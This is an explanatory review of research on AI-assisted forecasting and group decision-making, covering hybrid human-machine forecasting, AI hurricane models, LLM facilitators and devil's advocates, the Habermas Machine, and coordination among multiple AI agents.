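Before chatbots were widely used, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machine forecasts could improve on crowds of people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of one entry, SAGE, over eight months of 2019. In all, 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 real questions, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi or the number of flu cases.

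A control group of 538 people worked on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts. The 547 people using SAGE were randomly assigned to one of three displays:

- historical charts and news;
- the same, plus a forecast from a standard statistical model that extends past trends;
- the same, plus controls for changing the model, its data and its forecast.

The charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 of the 398 questions.

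SAGE's best official forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the control group's best, an improvement of about 10 per cent. But that forecast pooled SAGE's forecasters with the control group's, so it drew on about twice as many people. According to Benjamin and colleagues' breakdown, applying a better method of combining forecasts to the control group alone produced about 31 per cent of the gain. Adding SAGE's forecasters raised the share to 97 per cent, and adding machine forecasts accounted for the rest. The gain from adding SAGE's forecasters combines any effect of what they saw with the benefit of having more people.

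On questions with a strong machine model, pooled forecasts from people who saw model forecasts were 6 per cent better than those from people who did not. Adding machine forecasts to the pool improved scores by another 2 to 3 per cent. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. When Benjamin and colleagues simulated having fewer people per question, the machine forecasts were more useful because they kept accuracy from falling.

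How the forecasts are combined also matters. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), which used data from the same competition, adding machine forecasts to human ones improved accuracy only when the algorithm combining them could tell who had made each forecast. Otherwise, the Brier score stayed at 0.303.

The richer displays did not help the average individual. After adjustment for question difficulty, the control group's average score was slightly better than that of any SAGE group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters, because the best quarter of scores was better among people who saw them. But the people who saw model forecasts also had the most spread-out scores, and a wider spread improves the best quarter even without any effect of skill. People with the adjustable display rarely used the controls.

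Two other parts of SAGE did better. A half-hour of training in probability and in how far to trust the models, identical for everyone who received it, improved later accuracy by about half a standard deviation. SAGE also learned which questions each person tended to answer well and put those at the top of their list. After two months, people with personalised lists began to outperform those who saw a standard order, by up to 7 per cent, though part of this gain may come from steering people towards easier questions.

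### Graphs, tables and shown uncertainty

Cognitive fit theory suggests that people should see a trend more easily in a graph, and forecasting experiments support this. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Nigel Harvey and Fergus Bolger, who found that people forecast more accurately from graphs than from tables when the data had a trend, but somewhat more accurately from tables when it had none. Because the better display depends on whether there is a trend, and a computer can check for one, forecasting is one of the few tasks with a clear basis for switching between graphs and tables. The advantage of tables was small, though, so always showing a graph would reduce accuracy only slightly.

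Showing uncertainty seems to help people generally. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had people decide whether to pay for salting roads before a cold night. Those who saw how uncertain the temperature forecast was made better decisions than those who saw a single temperature, and those who saw both the uncertainty and advice did best. Everyone could be shown that same combination, without adapting it to each person. The study measured people's decisions rather than their forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment can't show how ranges affect people's own forecasts either, because its two advisers differed in many other ways.

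### How well AI forecasts alone

Much of this evidence dates from when machines forecast less accurately than good human crowds. As late as October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a modest lead over the best language models.

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters on standard questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from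 zero (p = 0.94), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, professionals still took the top four places.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the old baseline is correct, and the Institute makes it too. Forecasters could also copy the current market price, which the benchmark shows them on some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated that, by August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were shown. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this limits what the questions can measure more than it favours one side.

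Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to sales if the company raises its price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these as an open problem for AI. They are hard to score because the company will either raise the price or not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

These advances change what an experiment on assisted forecasting should measure. If an assistant forecasts as well as the best humans, a person who consults it and slightly changes its forecast may do worse than the assistant alone. Schoenegger and colleagues anticipated this in 2024 and compared it with chess, where a human partner improved a computer's play for about ten years but then no longer did.

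### Hurricane forecasters and a better model

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center look at the output of many computer models before publishing forecasts of each storm's track and strength. They began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2026 the center added it to some of the model blends its specialists consult.

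DeepMind's model nevertheless beat the official track forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports errors up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official ones at five days, and it had also led at most time ranges in 2025. It was still ahead in mid-October. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones. The best aid for forecasting strength was HCCA, the center's own blend, which weights the best-performing models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

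So experts can have a better forecast in front of them and still publish a less accurate one, much as the meta-analysis of people with AI found for choices in general. The model may still have made the official forecasts much more accurate, but every specialist had access to it, so there is no comparison group to show how large the official errors would have been without it.

The comparison also relies on hindsight, because forecasters don't know at the start of a season which model will turn out best. Some AI models were poor. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than historical averages did. This is a better excuse for the gap in 2025 than for the one in 2026, when forecasters had already seen a season of DeepMind's results.

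The center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and a county deciding whether to evacuate needs a steadier forecast. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. During Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than the official ones, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. Average track error also leaves out forecasters' work translating the storm forecast into the hazards people will face, which the center's director describes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

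The steadiness of the official track could explain all or only a little of the gap in accuracy between the specialists and the DeepMind model. Researchers could test this on past forecasts by averaging each DeepMind forecast with the ones just before it until its track moved as little between updates as the official track does, then comparing the errors. If the smoothed model were still clearly more accurate, the specialists would be losing accuracy for some other reason, most likely by giving too much weight to weaker models or their own judgement.

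## Support for groups that decide together

Proposals for adaptive displays often include fitting them to teams as well as individuals, but the trading experiment behind adaptive cognitive fit tested only people deciding alone. Unlike an individual, a group has to share facts that only one member knows. Its members also must not all rely on the same advice, or they will repeat its mistakes together, as the crowd of forecasters with a bad adviser may have done.

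### Facts that only one member knows

Researchers study the first need with a hidden profile, a task in which the best option looks worse than it is because its advantages are spread among the members. In an invented example, three managers choose between two suppliers, North and South. All three know the same three good points about North and one about South. Each also knows a further good point about South that the others don't.

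| Good points | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| What each manager knows alone | 3 | 2 |
| All the facts together | 3 | 4 |

All three managers favour North, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong option. Averaging their opinions would not help, because they all err in the same direction. If one manager mentions their extra fact, the other two see a tie, and nobody sees South ahead until at least two have shared theirs. Real groups often don't get that far, because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already like.

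In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested whether a facilitator could help groups decide. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact counts as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its rival Myloria 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

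Some groups had a facilitator built on GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds, kept track of pros and cons, and asked quiet members to contribute. Other groups had a human facilitator, only an opening message asking people to share what they knew, or no help. The researchers gave neither facilitator any facts about the cities.

| Help | Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | Every member added a new fact | Chose the best city |
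|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% | 31% |
| Opening message | 1.3 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 2.9 | 61% | 23% |

The AI facilitator drew out significantly more facts than the opening message, which is a fixed display. But the decisions did not improve, and the differences in the last column could easily be chance (p = 0.42). If the groups with the AI facilitator had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen Eldoron, so at least 40 per cent of them had the facts they needed and still chose another city. Their choices were more closely tied to what they said about Myloria, the early favourite, than to what they said about Eldoron.

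### Stepping in when the conversation needs it

A later facilitator did improve decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among three job candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the right choice had the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four of the ten, and each saw two more that the others did not.

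After each new message in the chat, the language model GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative when the group was agreeing too soon. The model wrote the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70. For example, if two members settled on a candidate within a minute while the third said nothing, the scores might be 30 for a summary, 75 for a nudge and 80 for a counterargument (invented figures), and the model would write an argument for another candidate. If someone posted while the model was writing, the system dropped the message and started again. The model never received the ratings.

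In one condition, everyone saw the facilitator's messages. In another, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw.

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Private facts mentioned about that candidate, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both improvements in accuracy were significant (p = 0.022), but a group counted as right only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, right or wrong. The odds of a unanimous vote were about four times as high with private facilitators as with none. If 60 per cent of unassisted groups were unanimous, for example, about 86 per cent of groups with private facilitators would be. Correct decisions would then rise from 33 to about 47 per cent even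 if unanimous groups were right no more often than before, which is more than half of the observed gain. Unanimity would account for a larger share of the gain if fewer unassisted groups were unanimous. A committee that decides by majority might therefore gain less.

The hiring task was also easier in one respect. All five members of a city group started out favouring the same wrong city. In the hiring groups, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one person had a reason to argue for the right one from the start. Córdova and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the choice and timing of the interventions. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in models, group sizes and payments.

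Neither experiment included the most obvious fixed display, a shared table that every member fills in before the discussion. In the hiring task, it would have shown all 30 ratings and reduced the decision to counting. Alsobay and colleagues turned off copying and pasting, partly to make it harder for people to share everything. At work, people often don't know in advance which facts belong in the table, and some have reasons to withhold information. A facilitator that follows the conversation may be more useful at work than in the laboratory, but that would need to be tested separately.

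### Arguing against the AI's advice

Groups tend to follow an AI's wrong advice more than individuals do, according to earlier research cited in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. People often play this role unconvincingly and worry about how the group will treat them, so Chiang and colleagues gave it to a language model, GPT-3.5.

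In one experiment, 350 people formed 120 groups, mostly of three, and predicted whether eight real defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone. The group then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of RiskComp's training data. Its predictions were right for 37.5 per cent of such defendants in the experiment and 62.5 per cent of the others.

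The advocate had four versions, which opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's first majority view and were either fixed or interactive. The fixed versions posted three short objections at the start. The interactive versions checked each message for reasoning about the case, then for agreement with the view they opposed, and wrote an objection only if they found both.

Compared with groups that had no advocate, only the interactive version that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). That is at most about 7 percentage points, since each decision was either right or wrong. The result is borderline and one of four comparisons, so it may be chance. Most of the improvement came on the kinds of defendant RiskComp had trained on, where its advice was better. The advocate was mainly meant to keep groups from following wrong predictions,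 but no version significantly reduced how often they did.

Groups with an interactive advocate were not significantly more accurate than groups with a fixed one. Three prepared objections might work nearly as well as an advocate that adapts to what people say.

People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.82 versus 4.41 out of five). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the groups uncomfortable.

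Disagreement is harder still when the dissenter has less power than everyone else. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways an AI can help the dissenter. Counterarguments written by the AI broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. When the AI instead paraphrased the dissenter's own messages to hide who had written them, participants often felt less satisfied and less safe speaking up.

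### One statement from many opinions

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a statement that a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
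2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these rankings as votes.
4. People rank the leading drafts themselves, then write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and people vote again.

Counting head-to-head votes favours compromise. Suppose two of five people are likely to rank three drafts A, B, C, two others C, B, A, and the fifth B, A, C. Draft B is the first choice of only one person, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

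Tessler and colleagues tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained and offered a bonus, but were not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones by about two to one.

Participants rated their position on each question before and after deliberating. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change in a separate experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions. The statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and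 their opinions had a weight of about 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

All these results concern agreement and preference. Most of the questions were political and had no correct answer to score, and the system does not check facts. Given the three managers' opinions about their suppliers, the system would presumably write a clear and fair statement in favour of North.

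*Towards Automating Deliberation*, a critique of the system, argues that it puts too much value on agreement and confines people to a private space, where they never argue with each other directly and have less chance to question where a claim came from. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that in step 3 the second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes.

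### One assistant each or one for everyone

A display that suits one member may make it harder for the group to work together. A finance director may read a table fastest and a sales manager a graph, but if each sees only their preferred format, the director can't tell what the manager means by "the third bar". If an assistant also chooses which facts each person sees, members can disagree without realising that they have different information.

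Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment compared private facilitators with a shared one in groups of people and found identical accuracy. With only 46 groups in each condition, it could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. Groups with private facilitators repeated facts everyone already had about half as often as groups with no facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned more private facts. People rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions, significantly so on seven, and the biggest difference was in how much it felt like a collaborator. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages.

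Simulations show how separate assistants can fail when people do not talk to one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which simulated users shared a limited resource. Either one AI agent served everyone, or each user had an agent that could message the other agents. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

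| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, each patient's facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% |

The clinic resembles a hidden profile. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents did almost as well as the single agent when all the facts about a patient came in one call (93 per cent against 97), but much worse when the facts were scattered (57 against 93). Claude's agents had a different problem. Like the city groups, they could collect the facts and still not use them. In 80 per cent of their failures with scattered facts, at least one agent had all the facts by the end but had not secured a timely appointment.

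In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request, such as only a side dish. Separate agents honoured it about half as often as a single agent. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it.

Fairly simple rules closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed with Claude Opus 5. Trying again honoured the request 46 per cent of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on facts heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised Claude's separate agents from 71 to 95 per cent. That beat the single agent's 84, though the single agent might have improved with the same instructions.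 Separate assistants can therefore work if they must share information before anyone acts.

These results apply only loosely to a management team. The users were simulated, they wanted different things, and they could not discuss the problem directly with each other. People who use private assistants in the same meeting can still ask each other what their screens show.

Giving everyone the same information can also make a group perform worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. The agents saw the same shared record but had different private prompts. With the model Sol, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent got a different number in its prompt, 6.00 with no number and 5.12 when all nine got the same number. The agents chose one of the resources about equally often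 whether their numbers matched or differed, so the gain came from how those choices were spread across groups. A common number apparently led agents in the same group to make similar choices when they needed to divide up.

A group choosing a supplier needs its members to think separately first, then see the same facts when they decide. The Habermas Machine follows this order by collecting private opinions before it shows everyone one statement, and RiskComp's users made their own predictions before they saw the model's. A display for teams could first help each person prepare in whatever form suits them, then switch everyone to one shared view. An experiment could test whether the order matters by giving some groups the shared view first.
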